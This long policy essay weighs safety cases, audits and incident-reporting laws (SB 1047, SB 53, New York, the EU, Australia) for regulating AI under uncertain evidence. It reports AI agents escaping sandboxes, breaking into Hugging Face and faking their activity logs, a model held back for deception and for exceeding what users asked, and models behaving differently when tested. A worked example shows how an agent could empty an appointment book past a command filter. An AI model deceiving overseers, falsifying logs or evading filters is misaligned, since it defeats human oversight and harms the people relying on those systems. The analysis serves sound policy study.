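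A council can use the five questions without knowing how often companies are wrong about safety, because the questions concern one particular claim. For example, it can ask whether this developer's customers could have noticed an outage and had anyone to report it to.

A researcher who wanted to find out how often such claims are wrong would have to choose them before knowing how they turned out. For example, the researcher could collect every statement companies made to legislators in 2026 about a lack of evidence of harm, and check them all in 2036. This would still miss some mistakes, because a wrong statement would look right if nobody had looked for the harm in the meantime.

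## Testing the claim that existing controls suffice

A developer may claim that existing controls are enough. This could mean that a law applies to the harm, that somebody can detect breaches and enforce the law, or that the controls make the harm less common. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

### Hiring software in New York

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, is meant to address bias in hiring software. Employers may use a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

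Enforcement has been much weaker. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. They couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that play a large part in a hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does.

The city agency in charge relied mainly on complaints. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the agency had received only two complaints in two years, which isn't surprising, since applicants seldom know that software rejected them. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

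Even perfect enforcement of Local Law 144 might not make hiring fairer, because the law requires employers to publish the audit but not to stop using a tool that does badly on it. Publication could still help, because a rejected applicant might use the audit to sue under older discrimination laws, or an embarrassed employer might switch tools. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to compare hiring before and after the law, or compare employers who comply with similar ones who don't.

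A lobbyist could therefore truthfully tell the council that city law already covers biased hiring software, although hardly anyone is checking and nobody knows whether the law has reduced bias. A control can also work without any law behind it. For example, a hospital that backs up its appointments every hour has a good defense against an AI agent that deletes them.

### How a safety case works

Developers can use a safety case to argue that safeguards like these are good enough. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. Buhl and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that companies and governments should use them for the most capable AI models. They thought developers could already write rudimentary safety cases, but that those for future systems would probably require significant research breakthroughs. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have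 since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of how AI researchers use the method.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed guide to current practice, drawing on a review of 112 studies. It divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence includes test results and records from use, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The developer also has to state the conditions of use and the acceptable level of risk, because "the agent is safe" is too vague on its own to be true or false.

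Suppose a developer wants to show that its agent can safely manage a hospital's appointments. Under the conditions of use, the agent can change only the appointment system, a filter checks each of its commands, and the hospital makes hourly backups. The acceptable risk is one outage of more than four hours per hospital every 100 years, and the developer claims that the agent meets this limit.

The developer argues that a long outage requires three failures. The agent must try to wipe the appointments, the filter must let the command through, and staff must take more than four hours to restore the data. The table gives invented evidence for each step, with upper limits from the rule of three. It assumes the agent performs 20,000 tasks a year.

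| Failure | Evidence | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to wipe the appointments | No attempts in 30,000 trial tasks | 2 attempts a year |
| The filter lets the command through | Blocked all 600 destructive commands that testers wrote | 0.5% of attempts |
| Staff take more than four hours to restore the data | Under four hours in all 30 drills | 10% of wipes |

Multiplying the limits gives 0.001 outages a year (2 × 0.005 × 0.1), or one every 1,000 years. That is a tenth of the acceptable level, and multiplying upper limits is already cautious if the failures are independent.

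The filter is the weakest control. The testers wrote 600 commands that looked destructive, but an agent could also empty the appointment book by canceling patients one at a time. The filter allows single cancellations because canceling is part of the agent's job. If the filter stopped none of these cancellations, the limit would rise to 0.2 outages a year, or one every five years, which is 20 times the acceptable level. The developer could cap how many appointments the agent may cancel in an hour, and then test the cap.

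Models can also recognize tests and behave differently in them, so 30,000 trials without a failure may be weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem.

A developer with a weaker agent might have argued more simply that the agent is incapable of doing the damage. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument. It does not depend on a filter, but it fails as soon as the hospital upgrades to a model that can do the damage.

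Upgrades are a more general problem. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products run on another company's model, which that company may change without notice. An aircraft maker, by contrast, can freeze its software after certification. If the model behind the hospital's agent changes, the 30,000 trials tested a system the hospital no longer uses. Lee and colleagues want developers to keep updating the safety case with results from live monitoring.

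They also describe safety cases that rest only on a comparison, such as the claim that an AI system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Often nobody certified the old arrangement as safe. Such a comparison is an argument about marginal risk, and it needs a stated limit too. For example, "no more outages than with human clerks" is reassuring only if the clerks seldom caused outages.

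### Danger shown and danger not ruled out

When its own evidence is inconclusive, a company must choose between adding safeguards only once tests show that a model is dangerous and adding them whenever tests fail to rule the danger out. This is the same choice between two burdens of proof, except that one company is on both sides.

Anthropic used the second test in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy called for stronger safeguards on any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one company trial, people with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high on planning to acquire a biological weapon as people with only the internet. Anthropic had not determined that the model could give enough help to require the safeguards, but it said it could no longer rule this out, though it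 had done so for every earlier model. It released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security against theft and with filters aimed at a narrow set of questions about such weapons.

The company was able to act on weak evidence partly because the precaution caused fairly little disruption. The company could still release the model, and most users would never notice the filters.

The two tests also give companies different incentives to do research. Suppose a company sets its limit at the point where a model makes beginners three times as successful at a dangerous task. A small trial gives an estimate of 2.5 times, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 4.8. This neither shows nor rules out that the model reaches the limit, so the company does nothing under the first test and adds safeguards under the second. A larger trial might narrow the range to between 2.2 and 2.8, and then the company could leave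 the safeguards out under either test. A company that wants to avoid safeguards therefore has a reason to pay for the larger trial under the second test, but may prefer to stay uncertain under the first.

However, the company still decides when a danger has been ruled out, and it can drop the test if meeting it becomes too burdensome. The test gets harder to meet as models improve, because there are more dangers that nobody can rule out, and the safeguards for the worst of them may not exist yet. When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, it explained that its tests could no longer show that some risks were low, but didn't show that they were high either. The new policy requires regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic also dropped an earlier promise to pause if the required safeguards weren't ready, and made any pause depend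 partly on what competitors do.

OpenAI went through a similar period of uncertainty with GPT-6 Astra. It first said that the model might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. After more tests, the company concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, that the model did reach that level. At this level, a model with suitable tools can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The classification required stronger safeguards. For a model like this, the practical difference between the two tests is which safeguards apply during the weeks after the company says the model might reach the level and before it confirms that the model does.

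### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

Later that month, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), but on September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked for (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

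This is good evidence that a company's own controls can stop a release, even shortly before the planned date and at some commercial cost. Anyone who says internal safety tests are only for show has to explain this evidence.

This case is weaker evidence that such controls are sufficient. OpenAI set the bar, ran the tests and judged the result, and it confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. If other models had narrowly missed the bar and gone on sale anyway, outsiders might not know. Comparing the new model with the previous one also shows only that the new one is worse, not whether the previous one was good enough. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report for the next version, with a section on deception, so outsiders can at least read what the company says about the problem.

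### The Nimrod safety case

Safety cases fail mainly because their writers already believe the conclusion and collect evidence to support it. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft flown by Britain's Royal Air Force. On September 2, 2006, one of the planes caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaked or overflowing fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe beside one of the tanks.

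The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined it for the government and published the Nimrod Review in 2009. He found that nearly everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified. QinetiQ, a defense company that was supposed to give independent advice, supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

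Thirty years of flying was also less evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft had changed. Engineers had added another hot-air pipe around 1979 and equipment for refueling in the air in 1982. And the record included a failure in November 2004, when a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod, which landed safely. Someone looking for danger could have started with that failure, but people who assumed the aircraft was safe had little reason to.

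Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the method encourages this mistake because engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. She recommended that they try to show it is unsafe instead, and pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. In the hospital example, an engineer asked to show that the filter works might write 600 destructive commands and watch it block them all, while one asked to empty the appointment book without triggering the filter would probably think of canceling appointments one at a time.

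Defenders of safety cases can reply that a written argument gives critics something to attack, and that the Nimrod team failed because it didn't do the work. Haddon-Cave kept the method, but wanted shorter documents and suggested calling them "risk cases". This reply is reasonable if somebody does attack the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that people working on AI safety cases seldom treat them as a way to reduce risk throughout a system's life. A developer that starts writing one a month before launch has already spent the money and announced the date, so it will be reluctant to find anything serious.

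How much a favorable safety case should reassure a council depends on how often an unsafe system would get one. Suppose the council starts with a 30 percent estimate of the chance of a safety gap. If developers produce favorable cases for 95 percent of safe systems and 80 percent of unsafe ones, a favorable case should lower that estimate only to about 27 percent. Suppose a hostile reviewer then rejects most of the cases for unsafe systems and a few for safe ones, so that 80 percent of all safe systems and 10 percent of all unsafe ones pass. A case that passes lowers the estimate to about 5 percent.

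### Who checks

Outside evaluators already test some models. GPT-6 Astra's system card includes alignment evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. How much they can find depends largely on their access. An evaluator who can only send a model questions may discover that it misbehaves, but can say little about how often it does so inside the company. To report that, the evaluator would need logs of real use, enough time to study them and permission to publish unfavorable results.

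Who pays the auditor also matters, and there is good evidence of this from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that 29 percent of audits under this system wrongly found that a factory met the pollution limit. In a two-year experiment, they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report compliance falsely, and the factories cut their pollution.

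The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgment about whether an AI model is deceptive. That probably makes the problem worse for AI, because an auditor who wants to please a client can do so more easily.

Auditing of the largest American developers is about to expand. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House announced the first deadlines on December 3. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for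 external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors at least a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors might check them against. The companies will write those standards themselves. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

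The accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A firm might help design a company's controls and then approve them, or accept a narrow scope and issue a favorable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and might well gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case suggests the worry is justified.

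Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, explain their methods and say what they left out. The last may matter most for the hospital. The White House wants controls that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could honestly approve such controls without checking what an agent might do in an appointment system it has permission to use.

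## Rules for when neither side can prove its case

A council can read the safety case, the audit and the incident record and still not know whether hospitals need protection from AI agents. It must then decide with limited evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that whether limited evidence justifies a rule depends on the kind of rule.

AI rules can be compared with food rules. Banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, because it limits what companies may sell. Requiring nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. If nobody knows whether an ingredient is harmful, that is a reason to hesitate before banning it, but also a reason to require the label, because researchers can't study the people who eat the ingredient until they know which foods contain it.

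Ignorance of the risk can favor a process rule, such as a duty to report incidents. The $50 million rule discussed earlier would halve the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. The council thinks that chance is equally likely to be 0.2 percent or 2 percent. The rule would lose an average of $40 million a year in the first case and gain $50 million in the second, so adopting it now gains $5 million a year on average. If a year of incident reports would reveal the true figure, the council could adopt the rule only if the chance was 2 percent, for an average gain of $25 million a year. The reports would then be worth $20 million a year, while a duty to file them might cost $5 million.

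If the council were already 98 percent sure of the higher figure, the reports would be worth less than $1 million a year, because they would hardly ever change its decision.

The reports must make it possible to distinguish 0.2 percent from 2 percent. Counting actual disasters for a year could not do that, so the reporting duty has to cover smaller failures with similar causes.

### The 15 proposals

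Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation and call them all "risk-agnostic", meaning that a legislature can adopt them without first deciding which danger is real. The table groups the goals by the evidence each would produce.

| Evidence about | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Which systems exist | Model registration; basic information and intended uses; records of computing power |
| How dangerous they could be | Government AI institutes; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments |
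| What safeguards developers have | Plans to reduce risks; security measures; shutdown procedures |
| What happens in use | Monitoring reports after release; labels on AI-generated content; incident reports; whistleblower protections |
| Whether the documents hold up | Access for authorities and the public; comparison with competitors' documents in court |

By one count, the EU had nine of 15 measures fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one, a government AI institute.

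Most of this evidence would come from developers, and none of the proposals puts a duty on the organizations that use AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while customers know their own plans but may never hear about the failures. If only developers have to report, the state will not learn about an outage that a hospital does not disclose.

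### Cost, overreach and paperwork

Critics say that 15 sets of requirements would burden developers too much. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules usually cost far less than substantive ones, and that the largest companies had already promised to meet the most expensive requirements, such as risk assessments and staged releases. But KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that four leading developers had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. When companies drop a voluntary practice, a law requiring it costs them more but also does more good.

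The reply on cost is also stronger for some process rules than for others. The outside validation in New York's Introduction 2602 is a process rule in form, but it acts as a ban on any system that validators can't assess. A council should therefore ask what happens to the product if the process ends without an answer.

Another worry is that reports will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. But incident reports record only failures. A council that reads 50 accounts of agents breaking into systems, and nothing about the millions of appointments that agents booked correctly, may overrate the danger. Requiring developers to report how much people use their agents would partly correct this.

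Paperwork can also accumulate without providing useful information, as it did with many of the EU's chemical registrations. Casper and colleagues think companies will take documents seriously if outsiders can read them and courts can compare them with those of competitors. But the law also has to require useful documents. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that state AI laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. After an agent escapes from a test, officials would also need to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agent had, and how long the company took to notice.

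People who want strict rules also have reason to be wary, because a government can keep collecting evidence forever or leave that work to the industry, as American officials did with leaded gasoline.

### SB 1047 and the veto

In 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, undergo annual outside audits, and maintain a kill switch. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

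Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose the bill. They called the concerns behind it hypothetical and said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. He also objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

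The members of Congress were right that nobody had seen an AI system cause mass deaths. That was a fair argument against the bill's ban on releasing models but a poor one against its audits and risk assessments, which made up most of the bill and would have produced some of the missing evidence.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI rules, as Government Technology reported. The experts accepted kinds of evidence that the letter to Newsom had discounted, such as simulations. They also outlined a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies choose how to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and government checks what they say.

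### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties.

- Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.
- All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and large ones must include summaries of their risk assessments.
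- Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.
- All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent threat to life, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the law also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. But the law leaves out the audits and the kill switch. Dropping the bar on releases fits Casper and colleagues' distinction, since that was a substantive rule, but dropping the audits doesn't.

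Federal pressure has not ended California's SB 53. The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, though Congress could still override SB 53. In November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues were advising California on how to implement the law. Their report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policies.

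### The first year of reports

The public has learned almost nothing from SB 53's incident reports, which the California Legislature exempted from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual summary, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, is due on January 1, 2027.

The year's best-known incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, apparently did not have to be reported under the law. A state emergency official told an August 10 hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

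Arnold and Llerena explain how such an attack could fall outside the definition. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They think the agents arguably deceived OpenAI, but doubt that the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

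In late August, after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs make the deception much clearer, but they came to light only because an investigation followed. A developer deciding within 15 days whether to report may not yet have that evidence. Arnold and Llerena point out that the law makes reporting depend on facts that the report is supposed to help establish.

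Voluntary disclosure filled some of the gap, but on OpenAI's terms. The investigators agreed to study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November under older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has tested these claims yet. If the January summary lists only a few incidents, it will be weak evidence of how often agents escape, because it will mostly omit escapes that injure nobody.

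### California asks for more

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. In August 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The next month, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which told officials to study a wider definition of reportable incidents, independent verification and a kill switch. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the order revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed.

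The Governor of California published the resulting recommendations on November 18 in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would set safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing, and expand incident reporting. It could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

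California is considering stricter rules because agents broke into other companies' systems, and it would probably be doing so even if SB 53 had never passed. SB 53's reports seem to have had little to do with it. Hugging Face itself detected the attack, and most of what legislators know comes from companies' voluntary disclosures, journalists and outside investigators. The proposal therefore seems to be weak evidence of a slippery slope, although someone who feared one could cite it as proof.

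The evidence supports some of the recommendations better than others. Escapes from test environments are a strong reason to widen reporting and to check how well developers contain their models. The case for a cap on AI that designs its successors depends more on predictions about what such systems would do.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That is plausible, because the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, but the incident would also have had to demonstrably increase the risk of mass harm. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who signed the letter, told Mission Local they didn't regret opposing the bill, and Khanna said regulation should be federal.

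### Deadlines in New York and the EU

New York and the EU set different deadlines for reporting incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets exact time limits.

| Rule | Time limit for a first report | Dates |
|---|---|---|
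| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent threat to life | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU code, most capable models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Duty since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious incidents | Postponed for most systems to December 2027 |

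A short reporting deadline achieves little if the definition leaves out most incidents. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena, so New York will get faster reports of the same few events. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face attack better, but the AI Act largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

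Fast reporting can also interfere with the response, because the engineers who write the report may be the ones trying to stop the attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice at first and a full account after the emergency. The EU code is similar, with updates during an incident and a final report within 60 days of its end.

They also warn about reporting duties that apply only when a company's own risk assessment finds something. Unless the law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, a company can avoid reporting by looking less carefully.

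### Crash reports for automated cars

The United States has several years' experience with a similar duty for cars. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order also covers crashes involving driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. At first, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes.

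A year later NHTSA published the first figures, covering about ten months. Companies had reported 130 crashes of cars with automated driving systems and 392 of cars with driver assistance. The reports gave the agency its first national count and individual crashes to investigate.

Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes, or 70 percent. This didn't show that its system was more dangerous than others, because NHTSA's order didn't require companies to report how many miles people drove with each system on. Tesla also had many such cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers heard about a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned readers not to use the counts to compare companies.

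Companies could also leave things out of their reports. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA, the federal auto safety regulator, didn't mention the dragging. There was video of the crash, and Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the agency and a $500,000 criminal fine. An AI developer that left something out of a report would be harder to catch if it held the only logs.

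NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car was towed. The change saves companies some work, but it means crash counts from before and after that date aren't directly comparable. If reported crashes fall, part of the drop will come from the new definition of a reportable crash.

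### Defaults, triggers and expiry dates

A council that adopts a process rule still has to decide what developers may do while it waits for evidence. SB 53 lets them release their models, while Introduction 2602 would not. A council can also allow only some uses. It makes sense to allow those whose harm people can undo, since the lesson from a mistake there is worth more than the harm it does.

The council can also adopt a trigger, which is a commitment to change the rule if specified evidence appears. Someone who thinks agents are harmless can accept a trigger because they should expect it never to take effect. A trigger also saves time. According to the essay in Transformer, a law might take another 24 months if legislators start work only after a model crosses a danger point.

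The essay describes three ways to enforce triggers: companies can adopt them voluntarily, governments can require companies to write and follow their own, or governments can write the triggers themselves. It favors the second, which SB 1047 would have required, because in 2024 nobody knew enough about dangerous capabilities to put particular triggers into law. That reasoning was sensible for bioweapons, where the tests were new, but it is less convincing for break-ins by agents, which officials can now define and count. The second approach also lets companies rewrite their triggers when they become inconvenient.

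When a rule has an expiry date, its supporters bear the burden of proof a second time, because the rule lapses if neither side can prove its case. In 1994 Congress banned many semiautomatic weapons for ten years. A 2004 study for the Justice Department found that renewing the ban would probably have a small effect on gun violence at best, perhaps too small to measure reliably. One reason was that the ban had exempted weapons and magazines people already owned. Congress did not renew the ban, so it expired.

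Legislators don't always reconsider a law when it is due to expire. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. By then, agencies relied on the powers, much as businesses come to rely on a product.

The burden of proof at renewal also affects what companies disclose. If a reporting duty expires unless its supporters can show it was useful, a developer that dislikes the duty has a reason to file reports too vague to be useful.

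### A rule for hospital agents

Suppose the council wants a rule for AI agents that can change hospital records. While it gathers evidence, it lets agents book and cancel appointments, which a hospital can restore from a backup, but it doesn't let them change drug orders. Whenever an agent enters a system without permission, its developer must send a short notice within 72 hours and a full account later. Developers must also report how many tasks their agents perform. Hospitals report every long outage, whatever the cause.

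To set the trigger, the council decides that it can tolerate two unauthorized entries per million tasks. The city's hospitals give agents about a million tasks each quarter. If developers report six or more unauthorized entries in a quarter, a staff member must approve every change an agent makes.

If the true rate is two per million, a quarter will reach six by chance less than 2 percent of the time. If it is eight per million, a quarter will reach six about 81 percent of the time. Over three years, there is still about an 18 percent chance that the tolerable rate of two per million would set off the trigger at least once. That risk is acceptable only because the council can lift the approval requirement again.

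The trigger works much less well if developers hide incidents. If they report only a third of them, a true rate of eight per million would set it off in about 5 percent of quarters. The council therefore has inspectors compare the reports with a sample of hospital logs. It also treats a missing task count as meeting the trigger, so a developer can't avoid the consequence by withholding the count.

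The reporting rule expires after three years, and the council divides the burden of proof for renewal. Supporters must show that someone has used the reports, for example that a hospital closed a security hole after a warning. If a developer has withheld reports, the rule continues for another year without such proof.

By contrast, the ban on changing drug orders stays until a developer shows that its agent is safe enough, because a wrong dose can kill. The developer can run a trial in which the agent only proposes orders and a pharmacist checks each one. If the pharmacists found no dangerous proposals among 1.5 million, the rule of three would give 95 percent confidence that the rate of dangerous proposals was no higher than about two per million, provided that the pharmacists would have caught every one.

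New models make this test harder to apply. If every upgrade resets the count to zero, a developer that releases a model every few months may never reach 1.5 million. If the count carries over, it may describe an agent that no hospital still uses. The council could let an upgraded agent keep part of the old count if it repeats a sample of the old trial with similar results, but the council would have to guess how much to keep.

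## Australia, 2025–2026: new rules paused until gaps were shown

In 2025, Australia's government faced much the same choice as the imaginary council. Its advisers told it not to add general AI rules until reviews had shown gaps in existing law, and it largely agreed. A year later, it was planning a regulator for AI companies.

Ed Husic, the industry minister, proposed the rules in September 2024 as ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Developers and the businesses that used their systems would have had to test those systems, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that they complied. The proposal also covered the most capable general-purpose models, because nobody could foresee all their uses. Two months later, a Senate inquiry asked for a dedicated law on high-risk uses that would name general-purpose models (Dickinson, 2024, *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry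 finds*).

Husic lost his post in May 2025. By August the governing Labor Party was split between his call for a comprehensive law and the "lighter touch" of his successor, Tim Ayres, according to *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release from Australians for AI Safety, which campaigns for stricter rules.

### The advice to pause

The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, published an interim report that month. The commission expected AI to add about 116 billion Australian dollars to the economy over ten years, and wanted a stable legal environment to encourage companies to invest. It also thought existing laws covered many of the harms people feared.

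The commission's draft recommendations appear in an appendix to Gradient Institute's *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025). The commission advised the government to finish its reviews of gaps in existing law and to pause the guardrails until they were done. Each review would examine how people use AI, how much risk AI adds in each use, and whether existing rules could cover that risk, perhaps with better guidance or enforcement. In its final report in December, the commission again advised a pause.

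This put a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wanted a law specifically about AI. They had to show that AI added a risk, that regulators couldn't handle it by adapting existing rules, and that a technology-neutral rule, one that applies whatever technology causes the harm, wasn't feasible. The draft set no deadline for the reviews beyond "as soon as possible", so a department that disliked the guardrails could keep them on hold by working slowly.

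Still, reviewing the law first was sensible for many products. Australia's medical device regulator already regulates companies that make diagnostic software, and a second set of tests might have cost them money without making patients safer. A review could identify such problems before Parliament passed a new law.

### Whether it was safe to wait

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research nonprofit, objected that the pause assumed waiting was safe, or at least that its risks were acceptable. It said the recommendations were so generic that none would need to change if "AI" were replaced with a new form of transport. It thought such advice was fine for ordinary credit-scoring software but not for the most advanced models.

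It gave three reasons. These models might improve at any speed from slow to extremely fast, so a review could be out of date by the time officials finished it. People use them for tasks that nobody planned, so reviewers who check known uses one at a time will miss some. Even developers understand little about how their models work internally, so it is hard to see how a regulator could reliably judge the risks.

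The commission could have replied that the officials who wrote the guardrails in 2024 couldn't predict AI's progress either. The Gradient Institute partly accepted this point. It asked for a national body to research and monitor advanced AI, rather than for broad mandatory rules straight away. Both sides could therefore accept a delay to the guardrails, and they disagreed mainly about what the government should do in the meantime. The commission wanted officials to compare AI's uses with existing laws, while the institute wanted scientists to keep measuring what the models could do.

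Australians for AI Safety thought the gaps had already been found. It answered the government's call for gap analysis with a survey of 64 experts, in which 80 percent rated the government's measures against unauthorized actions by AI agents as inadequate. The group warned that if an agent committed a crime its user hadn't authorized, its creator might not be held responsible. Ten months later, an OpenAI agent got into a government website.

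Most of the experts found the law inadequate for all five of the threats they assessed, so the survey would have seemed to predict whichever threat came first. Like the EU's consultation before the AI Act, it recorded opinions without testing any particular law. But officials could have followed up the warning about agents in 2025 by asking who would have to tell the government if a foreign company's agent broke into an Australian system.

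### From the National AI Plan to national standards

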